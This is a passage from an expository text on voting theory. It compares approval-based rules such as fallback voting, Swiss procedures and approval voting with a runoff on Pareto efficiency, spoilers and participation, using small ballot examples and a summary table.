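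The Swiss procedures satisfy the strong version, because x passes whenever y does, beats everyone y beats, and also beats y. Approval voting with a runoff satisfies only the weak version. On the three ballots above, any two candidates can be the finalists, and y wins if it faces z. Delemazure and colleagues call this rule Pareto-efficient, but they also require that some voter approve x and not y. In that case x has more approvals than y, so y can reach the runoff only with x, and loses to it.

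### Spoilers, and the rules compared

Sanver calls a new candidate a spoiler if its entry changes the result although it does not win. Approval voting has no spoilers, because a newcomer does not change the other candidates' approvals. Fallback voting is the most vulnerable to spoilers of the four rules Sanver compares, since a spoiler may need only one approval. Suppose 3 voters cast a b | and 2 cast b | a, so that a wins at level 1. Candidate x enters, and the ballots become a b | x twice, x a b | once and b | x a twice. Nobody has a majority at level 1, and b wins at level 2 by 4 to 3.

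Under preference approval voting, a spoiler must be majority-approved, as c is in the 1,200-voter example when it has 601 approvals. Under approval voting with a runoff, a spoiler must reach the runoff. The path-revised approval choice imposes neither condition. In the earlier thirteen-voter example, only four voters approve b, yet removing b changes the winner from a to c.

Approval voting's immunity depends on voters keeping their approval lines fixed when candidates enter or withdraw. Kamwa considers voters who approve a similar candidate when their favourite withdraws. If 4 voters cast a | b c, 3 cast b | c a and 2 cast c | b a, then a wins. If c withdraws and its two supporters approve b instead, b wins by 5 to 4.

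The table includes instant runoff, which is not monotonic, for comparison. A "dominated" candidate is one whom every voter ranks below some other candidate.

| Rule | Participation | Upper semicontinuity | Winner of the almost even split | A dominated candidate | Immune to spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | yes | yes | b | can tie | yes, if approvals stay the same |
| Fallback voting | no | no | a | can tie only if nobody has a majority | no |
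| Preference approval voting | no | no | a | can tie | no |
| Swiss procedures | no | no | a | cannot win | no |
| Approval voting with a runoff | no | yes, if ties stay unbroken | a | can tie | no |
| Path-revised approval choice | no | yes | b | can tie | no |
| Instant runoff | no | yes | a | cannot win | no |
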